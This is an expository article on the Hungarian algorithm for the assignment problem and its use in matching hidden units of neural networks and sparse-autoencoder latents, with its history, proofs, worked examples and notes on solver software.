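# The Hungarian algorithm and its use in matching units between neural networks

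## Why units must be matched, and the assignment problem

The Hungarian algorithm solves the assignment problem. Given two sets of equal size and a cost for every pair made of one member from each, it finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published it in 1955, in *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*, as a way to assign people to jobs. Researchers now also use it to match the internal units of two trained neural networks, so that paired units behave as similarly as possible. They need an algorithm for this because two networks can learn much the same units but store them in different orders.

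### Hidden units have no fixed order

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer between the input and the output consists of hidden units, and each hidden unit produces one number, its activation. The unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The next layer multiplies the activation by further weights, called the unit's outgoing weights. Training adjusts each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

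Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Unit 1 has incoming weights (1, 2), bias 0 and outgoing weight 5. Unit 2 has incoming weights (3, −1), bias 1 and outgoing weight −2. On the input (2, 1), unit 1 computes 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and unit 2 computes 6 − 1 + 1 = 6. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the output is 5·4 − 2·6 = 8. If the two units swap places and each keeps its own weights and bias, the activations become (6, 4), the outgoing weights become (−2, 5), and the output is still −2·6 + 5·4 = 8.

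Nothing depends on this particular input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the layer's output as a sum with one term per hidden unit,

$$\sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights of unit $j$. A sum is the same in whatever order one adds its terms.

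For wider layers matrix notation is handier. Let the incoming weights of the units be the rows of a matrix $W_1$ and their outgoing weights the columns of a matrix $W_2$, so that the network computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b)$. A reordering of the units, or permutation, corresponds to a permutation matrix $P$: a square table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. Reordering the units turns $W_1$ into $PW_1$, $b$ into $Pb$ and $W_2$ into $W_2P^\top$, and the function survives:

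$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x+Pb)=W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x+b)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b).$$

The first equality holds because $\sigma$ applies the same function to each coordinate, so reordering the coordinates before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. This invariance is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

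Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue several symmetries besides permutation. With ReLU, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output; with tanh, one can flip the sign of all of them. Two units can therefore make the same contribution to the next layer with different weights, which complicates comparing units by their weights. These symmetries depend on the activation function, whereas permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, provided all units in the layer share it.

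A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent orderings, where $n!$ is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to $n$. For 512 units, a modest width, that is about $10^{1166}$. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues put this total at $10^{3498}$ for a plain network with three layers of width 512 and at $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is $10^{82}$.

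Training does not select a common ordering of units. As Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, the usual random initialisations treat all units of a layer alike, and if the units are reordered at the start, gradient-based training gives the same result with the units reordered in the same way. Independent runs often learn essentially the same set of features in a layer, but which unit learns which feature depends on the initialisation. If two layers of 512 units had learned exactly the same features, unit 7 of the first would have one chance in 512 of corresponding to unit 7 of the second, and on average only one unit in the whole layer would match the unit with the same number. Comparing units by position is therefore meaningless, and averaging the two networks' weights position by position mostly blends unrelated units.

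One can try to give each unit in a network a fixed identity, for instance by freezing some weights at constants that differ between units. Bürgin and colleagues find that such designs do not always work. Real inputs tend to occupy only a small part of the input space, and on that part the units may still be effectively interchangeable, even though the frozen weights break the exact symmetry.

The problem recurs with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train on the activations of a larger model to interpret it. A language model packs more features into its activations than they have coordinates, so single units are often hard to interpret, and an SAE is meant to separate the features. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$, and its decoder reconstructs the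 original as $\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each coordinate of $z$ is called a latent. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector that detects a feature, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector that writes the feature back. With $W_{\text{enc}}$ in place of $W_1$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ in place of $W_2$, the algebra above applies unchanged. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts the latents of a trained SAE by importance without changing its reconstructions. Two SAEs may therefore learn the same features but number them differently, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes solving an assignment problem as the usual way to match them.

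### The assignment problem

Number the units of network A from 1 to $n$ and those of network B likewise. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of pairing unit $i$ of A with unit $j$ of B, some measure of how differently the two behave. These numbers form the cost matrix $C$. The assignment problem, in the form that Schrijver (2005), in *On the History of Combinatorial Optimization (Till 1960)*, gives it, asks for the permutation $\pi$ of $1,\dots,n$ that makes

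$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{i,\pi(i)}$$

as small as possible. The sum takes one entry from each row of the matrix and never uses a column twice. The answer is also exactly what one needs to reorder network B: put a 1 in row $i$ and column $\pi(i)$ of a table of zeros, and the result is a permutation matrix $P$ for which $PW_1$ lists B's units in the order of their partners in A.

Often the natural measure is a similarity, where more is better, such as the correlation between two units' activations. Maximising a total of similarities $s_{ij}$ is the same as minimising a total of costs $c_{ij}=-s_{ij}$. To make the costs non-negative, one can subtract every similarity from the largest one, as Munkres (1957) did with ratings of workers in *Algorithms for the Assignment and Transportation Problems*. This adds the same constant to every cost, so the total for each complete pairing changes by $n$ times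 that constant and the ranking of the pairings stays the same.

Greedy matching takes the most similar pair of units, sets both aside, and repeats with the units left. It can go wrong even with two units on each side.

| Similarity | Unit 1 of B | Unit 2 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 of A | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy pairing first matches unit 1 of A with unit 1 of B, at a similarity of 0.9. That leaves unit 2 of A with unit 2 of B, at 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Moving from the best match to the second-best lowers the similarity by only 0.1 for unit 1 of A but by 0.7 for unit 2 of A, and the greedy rule doesn't compare these losses. When similarities are non-negative, the greedy total is at least half the best total, because each pair the rule picks can block at most two pairs of the best solution, neither of them more similar than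 the pair picked. This is a poor guarantee for someone who wants to know which unit corresponds to which, and in the example the greedy rule gets both pairs wrong.

Matching each unit of A to its nearest counterpart in B also fails, because both units of A would be matched to unit 1 of B, leaving unit 2 of B without a partner. The same conflict occurs among real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared the Hungarian pairing of latents with a nearest-counterpart rule. The latents that did better under the nearest-counterpart rule were those whose nearest counterpart was paired with another latent in the Hungarian matching.

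Trying every possible matching would find the best one, but 512 units have far too many matchings to search. In the 1940s, the psychologist Robert Thorndike asked a mathematician how to assign personnel to jobs. The mathematician replied that there was "no problem", because the number of permutations is finite. Schrijver quotes Thorndike's complaint that ten men and ten jobs already give more than three and a half million permutations.

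### A linear program with whole-number solutions

The problem has two other standard descriptions. One uses a bipartite graph, whose nodes fall into two groups with every edge running from one group to the other. Here the groups are the units of A and the units of B, and the edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $c_{ij}$. A complete pairing is a perfect matching, a set of edges that touches every node exactly once, and the task is to find the one with the least total weight. Bertsekas (1981) sets the problem up this way, with sources on one side and sinks on the other. The graph makes it easier to follow algorithms that improve a partial pairing by tracing a path back and forth between the two groups.

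The other description is a linear program, meaning the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Let $x_{ij}$ be the degree to which unit $i$ goes with unit $j$, and

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}=1,\ \ \sum_i x_{ij}=1,\ \ x_{ij}\ge 0.$$

A matrix that meets these constraints is called doubly stochastic. Permutation matrices qualify, but so do matrices with fractional entries, in which, for example, unit 3 of A is matched half to unit 5 of B and half to unit 9. A fractional matching can't be used to reorder a network's units, so the program seems to solve a different problem, with many more candidate solutions.

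A theorem usually named after Garrett Birkhoff, who published it in 1946, removes the difficulty: every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Kuhn (2012), in *A tale of three eras*, traces the essential step to the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig, who had shown that a non-negative, non-zero matrix whose rows and columns all have the same sum contains a positive multiple of a permutation matrix. Subtracting the largest multiple that leaves no entry negative makes at least one more entry zero and keeps the row and column sums equal to one another, so the step can be repeated until every entry is zero. The subtracted multiples are the weights of the average, and they add up to 1.

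The cost of any fractional solution is therefore a weighted average of the costs of complete pairings, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. So some permutation matrix is always optimal. In the greedy example, every doubly stochastic matrix with two rows puts some weight $t$ on the diagonal pairing and $1-t$ on the other. The total similarity is $1.0\,t+1.6\,(1-t)$, which is largest at $t=0$, where the matrix is a permutation. If two pairings tie for best, every mixture of them ties as well, but a solver that stops only at the corners of the allowed region will return one of the unmixed pairings.

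Written as a linear program, the problem has $n^2$ variables and $2n$ equations instead of $n!$ candidates to search, so general-purpose methods can solve it. In 1952 the statistician D. F. Votaw reported that an early American computer, the SEAC, had solved a 10-by-10 assignment problem in 20 minutes with the simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programs. The linear program also has a dual program, whose variables are called potentials. There is one potential for each row and one for each column, and Kuhn's faster method adjusts them as it runs.

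### Origins of the method

The name refers to Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. In 1931 Kőnig proved that, in a table of zeros and ones, the largest number of ones with no two in the same row or column equals the smallest number of rows and columns that together cover all the ones. Egerváry extended the theorem that year to tables of general weights, and so to the assignment problem. In 1953 Kuhn came across a footnote to Egerváry's paper, taught himself enough Hungarian in two weeks to translate it, and found in it a way to reduce the general problem to a series of zero-one problems. That autumn he solved several 12-by-12 cases by hand, each in under two hours. His 1955 paper proved only that the method finishes. In 1957 James Munkres published a variant that needs at most 2,085 elementary operations on rows and columns for a 10-by-10 problem, whereas a full search would check 3,628,800 pairings.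 Carl Gustav Jacobi, who died in 1851, had anticipated them all while seeking a bound on the order of a system of differential equations. Ollivier (2009), in *Jacobi's bound and normal forms computations*, dates his manuscripts to between 1834 and 1845; Jacobi's editors printed them in Latin in 1865 and 1866. According to Ollivier (2021), in *Jacobi's Bound*, the mathematician Richard Cohn was the first to mention Jacobi's contribution, in 1983, but Kuhn heard of it only when Ollivier wrote to him in early 2006. Kuhn then worked one example by both methods, found that they matched at every stage, and concluded that the algorithms were the same, except that Jacobi adds constants only to the rows, while Kuhn adjusts the columns too.

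## How the Hungarian method finds the cheapest pairing

Adding the same constant to every entry in a row or column of the matrix does not change which pairing is cheapest, because a complete pairing takes exactly one entry from each row and each column. If every cost in row 3 falls by 0.2, the total of every pairing also falls by 0.2. A unit of network A that resembles nothing in network B has high costs throughout its row, but it must still have a partner, so only the differences within the row affect which one it gets.

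The method uses this freedom to reach a matrix whose solution is easy to read off. Suppose the subtractions leave no negative entries and the matrix contains $n$ independent zeros, meaning that no two share a row or column. These zeros form a pairing with a total of zero. Since no entry is negative, no pairing can have a lower total, so this one is optimal for the new matrix and therefore for the original.

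Subtracting row and column minimums is enough to solve the two-unit example on which greedy matching failed. Subtracting each similarity from 0.9 gives the costs (0, 0.1) in the first row and (0.1, 0.8) in the second. Subtracting each row's smallest entry leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.7), and doing the same for the columns leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.6). The zeros in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1 are independent, and they give the pairing with a total similarity of 1.6.

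### Potentials prove that a pairing is optimal

Let $u_i$ be the total amount subtracted from row $i$ and $v_j$ the total amount subtracted from column $j$, with additions counting as negative. These numbers are the potentials. What remains of each cost is the reduced cost,

$$\bar c_{ij}=c_{ij}-u_i-v_j .$$

The method keeps every reduced cost at zero or above, which is the same as requiring $u_i+v_j\le c_{ij}$ for every pair. For any complete pairing $\pi$, the total cost then splits into three sums:

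$$\sum_i c_{i,\pi(i)}=\sum_i u_i+\sum_j v_j+\sum_i \bar c_{i,\pi(i)} .$$

Every pairing uses each row and each column once, so the potentials add up to the same total for every pairing. The sum of a pairing's reduced costs is never negative, so this total is a lower bound on the cost of every pairing. A complete pairing whose reduced costs are all zero meets the bound, so no pairing can cost less. In the two-unit example, the row potentials are 0 and 0.1 and the column potentials are 0 and 0.1. They add up to 0.2, which is also the cost of the chosen pairing (0.1 + 0.1).

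The converse also holds. If the potentials add up to the minimum cost, every optimal pairing must consist of zeros, since a single positive reduced cost would raise its total above the minimum. Dell'Amico and Toth (2000), in *Algorithms and codes for dense assignment problems*, write this condition as $x_{ij}\bar c_{ij}=0$, where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a chosen pair and 0 otherwise. In linear programming it is called complementary slackness. Given a pairing and its potentials, one can verify that the pairing is optimal without solving the problem again, by checking that no reduced cost is negative and that the pairing's total cost equals the sum of the potentials.

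Kuhn's 1955 paper gave the potentials a concrete meaning, in a version of the problem where the numbers are ratings to maximise. A budget allots an amount to each person and each job, and it is adequate if the two amounts for any person and job add up to at least that person's rating in the job. The total rating of an assignment therefore cannot exceed the total of an adequate budget. Finding the best assignment and finding the smallest adequate budget are equivalent problems, and the second is the dual linear program.

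### Kőnig's theorem and what to do when zeros run short

Subtracting minima puts a zero in every row and column, but the zeros may not allow a complete pairing. For example, three rows might have their only zero in the same column. The method then has to create new zeros, which it can always do because of Kőnig's theorem. According to the theorem, applied here to zeros instead of ones, the largest number of independent zeros (zeros that share no row or column) equals the smallest number of rows and columns that together cover every zero.

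Covering $k$ independent zeros takes at least $k$ lines, because no line contains two of them. When $k$ is the largest possible number of independent zeros, $k$ lines are also enough to cover every zero in the matrix. Kuhn proved this in *Variants of the Hungarian Method for Assignment Problems* by drawing a directed graph on the chosen zeros, and his argument applies directly to the matrix.

The method stars a largest possible set of independent zeros, where a star in row $i$ and column $j$ means that column $j$ is assigned to row $i$. An assigned row is movable if it has another zero in a column that is either free or assigned to a movable row. An unassigned row cannot have a zero in a free column, because that zero could also be starred. It also cannot have a zero in a column assigned to a movable row, because that row could be moved to another column, starting a chain of moves that ends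 in a free column and makes room for one more star.

The method covers every movable row, and the column of every star in a row that is not movable, using one line per star. These lines cover every zero. If a zero's column is not covered, that column must be free or held by a movable row. As just shown, the zero's own row must then hold a column. That makes the row movable, so it is covered.

When $k$ is smaller than $n$, the method uses the cover to improve the potentials. Let $h$ be the smallest uncovered entry, which is positive because the lines cover all the zeros. The method subtracts $h$ from every uncovered row and adds $h$ to every covered column. Uncovered entries fall by $h$, entries covered once stay the same, and entries covered twice rise by $h$. No entry becomes negative, and at least one new zero appears.

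With $r$ covered rows and $s$ covered columns, where $r+s=k$, the sum of the potentials changes by

$$(n-r)h-sh=(n-k)h .$$

Each shift therefore raises the lower bound on the cost. If covering the zeros took all $n$ lines, a shift would not raise the bound, but then there would be $n$ independent zeros and the problem would already be solved.

### Munkres's procedure

Kőnig's theorem guarantees that a cover with as many lines as stars exists, but the algorithm still has to find it. Munkres organized the search using marks on the matrix: stars for the current pairing, primes for zeros that a row could switch to, and covered lines.

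1. Subtract from each row its smallest entry, then from each column of the result its smallest entry.
2. Go through the zeros in turn and star each one that has no star in its row or column. Cover every column that contains a star. If this covers all $n$ columns, the stars are the answer.
3. Choose an uncovered zero and prime it. If its row contains a star, cover the row, uncover the star's column, and repeat this step. If its row contains no star, go to step 4. When no uncovered zero is left, go to step 5.
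4. Starting from the last primed zero, move to the star in its column, then to the prime in that star's row, then to the star in that prime's column, and so on until a prime has no star in its column. Remove the stars on this path and star its primes. Erase all primes, uncover every row and cover every column that contains a star. Stop if this covers all the columns; otherwise return to step 3.
5. Find the smallest uncovered entry $h$. Add it to every covered row and subtract it from every uncovered column. Keep all marks and covered lines, and return to step 3.

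Step 3 searches for rows that can move from their starred column to another. An uncovered zero lies either in a free column or in one whose current row the search has already found can move. If the zero's row has a star, that row can move too, so the algorithm uncovers the star's column and covers the row instead. Each star stays under exactly one line, and there are never more lines than stars. If no uncovered zeros remain, the lines form the smallest cover described by Kőnig's theorem, and the stars are a largest set of independent zeros.

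If a row has a primed zero but no star, it can join the pairing, and step 4 makes the necessary switches. The path alternates between primes and stars and has a prime at both ends, so swapping the marks adds one star. Munkres had to show that the path never stops early or loops. When the path reaches a star, the star's column is uncovered, so its row must be covered. Step 3 covers a row only after priming a zero in it, so the next prime exists. It is also older than the previous prime, which lies in the star's column, because step 3 uncovered that column only after making the older prime. The path therefore keeps moving to older primes and must end.

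The shift in step 5 changes every entry in the same way as the one described above. The two versions differ only by a constant moved from the column potentials to the row potentials, which leaves their sum unchanged. Each star and prime is covered by exactly one line, so they all remain zeros. The search can therefore continue where it left off, and Munkres remarks that starting it again "would be foolish".

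Kuhn's 1955 argument that the method must end relied on whole numbers. With integer ratings, each shift moves the bound by at least 1, and the bound cannot pass the best total. But correlations between units are fractions, and with fractions the shifts could in principle keep getting smaller, so that the bound never reaches the best total. Munkres solved this by counting covered rows, a count that does not depend on the size of the costs. Each shift creates a zero in an uncovered position. Either the search from there reaches a row without a star, and the pairing grows, or the zero's row holds a star, and step 3 covers one more row. Rows stay covered until the pairing grows, so it must grow after at most $n$ shifts, and it can grow at most $n$ times.

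### Kuhn's example, worked through

Kuhn illustrated the method in 2012 with four people and four jobs. The entries are ratings, and the aim is the largest total.

| Rating | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The cost of a pair is minus its rating. To avoid extra minus signs, Kuhn also reverses the sign of the potentials. For each pair, the row and column potentials must then add up to at least the rating, and the reduced cost is that sum minus the rating. The sum of all potentials is an upper bound on the total rating.

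The calculation starts with the column maxima, 8, 7, 9 and 9, as the column potentials and zero as the potential for each row. Subtracting each rating from its column's maximum leaves the rows (0, 0, 0, 0), (3, 5, 2, 1), (3, 6, 5, 1) and (6, 5, 7, 3). The smallest entries in these rows are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and subtracting each from its row gives the first reduced matrix, shown with the potentials in brackets.

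| Reduced cost | Column 1 (8) | Column 2 (7) | Column 3 (9) | Column 4 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0) | 0★ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 (−1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0★ |
| Row 3 (−1) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 4 (−3) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Munkres's order, rows before columns, leads to the same matrix here. The potentials add up to 33 − 5 = 28, so no assignment can total more than 28. Going row by row, the method stars the zeros at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4. The only zeros in rows 3 and 4 are in column 4, which already contains row 2's star.

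The method covers columns 1 and 4. The zero in row 1, column 2 is uncovered, so the method primes it, covers row 1 and uncovers column 1. Row 1 and column 4 now cover all the zeros, and the number of lines equals the number of starred zeros, which is two. The smallest uncovered entry is the 1 in row 2, column 3. Kuhn's version of the shift then lowers the potentials of rows 2, 3 and 4 by 1 and raises the potential of column 4 by 1.

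| Reduced cost | Column 1 (8) | Column 2 (7) | Column 3 (9) | Column 4 (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0) | 0★ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 (−2) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0★ |
| Row 3 (−2) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 4 (−4) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The bound drops by $(4-2)\cdot 1 = 2$, to 34 − 8 = 26. Row 2 now has a zero in column 3. We prime it, cover row 2 and uncover column 4. This uncovers the zero in row 3, column 4, and row 3 has no star. The alternating path runs from that zero to the star in row 2, column 4, then to the prime in row 2, column 3, where it stops because column 3 has no star. Swapping the marks gives column 4 to row 3 and moves row 2 to column 3. Rows 1, 2 and 3 are now paired with columns 1, 3 and 4, respectively.

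Row 4 is still unmatched, and its only zero is in column 4. Three lines can cover all the zeros in more than one way. Munkres's search gives row 1 and columns 3 and 4, while Kuhn chose rows 1 and 2 and column 4. With Kuhn's choice, the smallest uncovered entry is again 1, in row 3, column 1 and in row 4, column 2. The method then lowers the potentials of rows 3 and 4 by 1 and raises that of column 4 by 1.

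| Reduced cost | Column 1 (8) | Column 2 (7) | Column 3 (9) | Column 4 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0) | 0★ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 (−2) | 1 | 3 | 0★ | 1 |
| Row 3 (−3) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0★ |
| Row 4 (−5) | 1 | 0★ | 2 | 0 |

The new zero in row 4, column 2 has no other star in its row or column, so it completes the pairing. Rows 1 to 4 take columns 1, 3, 4 and 2, with ratings 8 + 7 + 8 + 2 = 25. The column potentials (8, 7, 9 and 11) add up to 35, and the row potentials (0, −2, −3 and −5) add up to −10. Together they give an upper bound of 25 on the total rating, so no assignment does better. Greedy matching, which starts with one of the 9s in row 1, reaches 24 at best.

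Jacobi's form of the calculation gives a quick check. Adding 0, 2, 3 and 5 to the four rows of ratings makes the largest entries in the columns 8, 7, 9 and 11, and one can pick a largest entry from each column without using any row twice. No other choice of one entry per column can have a higher total, because each of these entries is already the largest in its column.

Munkres's cover ends with different potentials, 8, 7, 10 and 11 for the columns and 0, −3, −3 and −5 for the rows. They too add up to 25, so they also prove that 25 is optimal. The zeros in the last table allow a second optimal pairing, which matches rows 1 to 4 with columns 2, 3, 1 and 4, for a total of 7 + 7 + 5 + 6 = 25. There are no others, because every optimal pairing must lie on these zeros and they allow no third complete pairing. Which of the two a program returns depends on the order in which it examines the zeros.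 Rows 1, 3 and 4 have different partners in the two solutions, so a tie in the total can leave most individual matches undecided.

### One row at a time

Drawing covering lines suits work by hand, and the documentation for couplr, an R package of assignment solvers, describes Munkres's matrix form as the version usually taught. Most software instead starts with an empty pairing and adds the rows one at a time, each time making the lowest-cost set of changes that gives the new row a partner.

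On Kuhn's matrix the process goes like this:

| Row added | Changes | Effect on total | Best total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Row 1 takes column 3 | +9 | 9 |
| Row 2 | Row 2 takes column 4 | +8 | 17 |
| Row 3 | Row 3 takes column 4, row 2 moves to column 3, row 1 moves to column 1 | +8 − 1 − 1 | 23 |
| Row 4 | Row 4 takes column 2 | +2 | 25 |

Assigning row 3 to the free column 1 would have left the other rows' assignments unchanged but added only 5, while the chain of moves adds 6.

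In the bipartite graph, such a chain is an augmenting path. It starts at the new row, alternates between columns and the rows that currently hold them, and ends at a free column. The graph has an arc from each row to every column it does not hold, and from each held column to the row that holds it. Dell'Amico and Toth give each row-to-column arc a length equal to the reduced cost of its pair, and each column-to-row arc a length of zero. The shortest augmenting path then gives the cheapest set of changes.

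It isn't obvious that reduced costs give the right answer here, since what matters is the change in the original costs. Suppose the path starts at the new row $s$ and ends at the free column $t$. The change in cost is the cost of the pairs it creates minus the cost of the pairs it breaks. Every broken pair $(i,j)$ had a reduced cost of zero, so its cost was exactly $u_i+v_j$. The potentials of all the rows and columns in the middle of the path therefore cancel, which leaves

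$$\text{change in cost}=\text{length of the path}+u_s+v_t .$$

The term $u_s$ is the same for every path out of row $s$. In the row-by-row version, all potentials start at zero and a column's potential changes only after that column is paired with a row, so $v_t=0$ for every free column. The shortest path therefore also gives the lowest-cost change to the pairing.

Reduced costs are also never negative, so the method can use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths when no arc has a negative length. The algorithm keeps a provisional distance for each column and repeatedly settles the unsettled column with the smallest distance. If that column is free, the search ends. If it is already paired with a row, the algorithm checks whether continuing through that row gives a shorter path to any other column.

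Row 3 of the example illustrates the search. Each cost is the negative of a rating. When the method reaches row 3, rows 1 and 2 have potentials −9 and −8, and all column potentials are still zero. Row 3 gets the potential −8, the largest value that leaves none of its reduced costs negative. Its distances to the four columns are then 3, 7, 4 and 0.

Column 4 is nearest, at distance 0, but it is already matched to row 2. The reduced costs from row 2 to columns 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 1, which become their distances. Column 3 is next, at distance 1, and is matched to row 1. The reduced costs from row 1 to columns 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, so their distances fall to 2 and 3. Column 1 is now the nearest and is unmatched, so the shortest path has length 2. Adding the new row's potential of −8 gives a change in cost of −6, which is the gain of 6 in the table.

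Before making the changes, the algorithm updates the potentials so that every pair on the path has a reduced cost of zero. Let $D$ be the length of the path and $d_j$ the distance at which the search settled column $j$. The new row's potential rises by $D$. For each held column $j$ that the search settled, the column's potential falls by $D-d_j$ and the potential of the row holding it rises by the same amount. Here row 3's potential rises by 2, to −6. Column 4's falls by 2 and row 2's rises by 2, while column 3's falls by 1 and row 1's rises by 1. No reduced cost becomes negative, and the search for the next row can begin.

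Lecture slides from Princeton University, which call the potentials prices, base the correctness proof on the fact that the algorithm has a matching and prices compatible with it at every stage. After three rows of Kuhn's example, the pairing has a total of 23, the best that rows 1 to 3 can achieve with any three columns. After the fourth row, the potentials with their signs reversed are 7, 5, 4 and 2 for the rows and 1, 0, 2 and 4 for the columns. These are Kuhn's final potentials with 7 added to each row potential and subtracted from each column potential.

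This is still Kuhn's method. Dell'Amico and Toth point out that one shortest augmenting path corresponds to a series of Hungarian steps, made up of all the searches and shifts between one new pair and the next. The distances that Dijkstra's algorithm finds are the accumulated shifts. cp-algorithms' *Hungarian algorithm for solving the assignment problem* presents both forms and gets the second by considering the rows one at a time instead of all at once. During such a search, the reached rows outnumber the reached columns by one, because the new row is the only one of them not yet paired with a column. A shift of $h$ therefore raises the sum of the potentials by $h$, whereas the same shift in a search from all unpaired rows can raise it by several times as much.

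Kuhn noticed this trade-off in 1956 in a variant by the mathematician Marshall Hall that starts from a single unassigned column. He thought it might make the search simpler but each shift's improvement smaller. He compared it with three other search methods, including Munkres's, and found that none was best for all matrices. On large problems, the row-by-row form runs faster because it reuses the work of one search step in the next.

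Researchers who report matching units "with the Hungarian algorithm" have usually run a newer procedure based on shortest augmenting paths, which finds the same total as Munkres's procedure. The solver that couplr calls "hungarian" works this way. SciPy, the standard Python library for scientific computing, describes its solver as a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, which belongs to the same family. SciPy's code, by Larsen, adds one row at a time and updates the potentials as described above. It also accepts a matrix with more columns than rows, leaving some columns unmatched.

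Two programs may still return different pairings when several tie for the lowest total cost. Larsen's code lists the columns in reverse order so that, when all costs are equal, it pairs row 1 with column 1, row 2 with column 2 and so on. If units are matched to others with the same number, the column order may therefore be the reason.

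## Running time, memory and the choice of solver

Munkres's procedure always finishes, but on wide layers it is slow. When the pairing has $m$ stars, adding the next one can take $m-1$ shifts. Each shift, together with the search that follows it, costs at most $3n+m+4$ operations, most of them on whole rows or columns, such as scanning a column or subtracting a number from it. Munkres added up these costs for every $m$ from 1 to $n-1$, along with smaller terms for starting and finishing, and got a maximum of

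$$\frac{11n^3+12n^2+31n}{6}$$

operations. For $n=10$ this is the 2,085 mentioned earlier, and for 512 units it is about 247 million. An operation on a row or column touches up to $n$ entries, so the number of elementary steps grows as $n^4$, and doubling the width of a layer can multiply the work by 16.

Much of that work is repeated, because at every shift the procedure searches the whole uncovered part of the matrix for its smallest entry and then rewrites the matrix, which takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. A program can instead leave the matrix unchanged, store the potentials separately, and keep one extra number for each column the search has not reached, the smallest reduced cost between that column and any row reached so far. Kwok (2025), in *A Faster Algorithm for Maximum Weight Matching on Unrestricted Bipartite Graphs*, calls this number the column's slack. When the search reaches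 a new row, the program computes that row's $n$ reduced costs and lowers a column's slack wherever the new reduced cost is smaller. The next shift is the smallest slack, which the program finds by checking at most $n$ numbers instead of $n^2$. Each reached row now takes on the order of $n$ steps. A search reaches at most $n$ rows and there are $n$ searches, so the total is on the order of $n^3$ steps.

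The shortest-path form, which Kwok traces to Tomizawa in 1971 and to Edmonds and Karp in 1972, has the same bound. On a full matrix, a plain version of Dijkstra's algorithm takes about $n^2$ steps per search, and its provisional distances serve the same purpose as the slacks.

### Faster algorithms on paper

Theorists have proved running-time bounds well below $n^3$. Some of these bounds depend on $E$, the number of edges, or pairs that the problem allows. In 1987 Fredman and Tarjan proved a bound of order $nE+n^2\log n$. This is no improvement for a full matrix, where $E=n^2$, but if each of 131,072 latents has only 100 permitted partners, the bound is roughly a thousandth of $n^3$, ignoring constant factors. For whole-number costs of at most $N$, Gabow and Tarjan proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n}\,E\log(nN)$ in 1989.

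The best bound in Kwok's survey is $E^{1+o(1)}$, which Li Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 for whole-number costs that are not too large. Their algorithm solves minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Assignment is the special case in which every row sends one unit and every column receives one. The $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, so on a full matrix the time is almost proportional to the number of entries.

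The restriction to whole numbers matters little for matching units, because one can multiply all similarities by a million and round them, which lowers the mean similarity per pair by at most a millionth. However, these bounds leave out constant factors, and $E^{o(1)}$ can hide a large factor at any size that people solve in practice. Kwok describes the Hungarian algorithm as the most widely adopted method because it performs well in practice, especially on dense graphs. It also usually runs much faster than its worst case, as the timings below show.

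### What common software runs

Roy Jonker and Anton Volgenant published the method behind most current solvers in the 1980s. It first builds a partial pairing with quick passes over the matrix, then completes it with shortest augmenting paths. In *Native Rectangular Linear Assignment with Implicit Rejection*, Siv, Reme and colleagues (2026) switched off the first stage in their own solver, and the typical problem took 3.6 to 4.1 times as long. On one set of 256-by-320 problems, the quick passes had settled every row, and without them the solver had to run 256 path searches.

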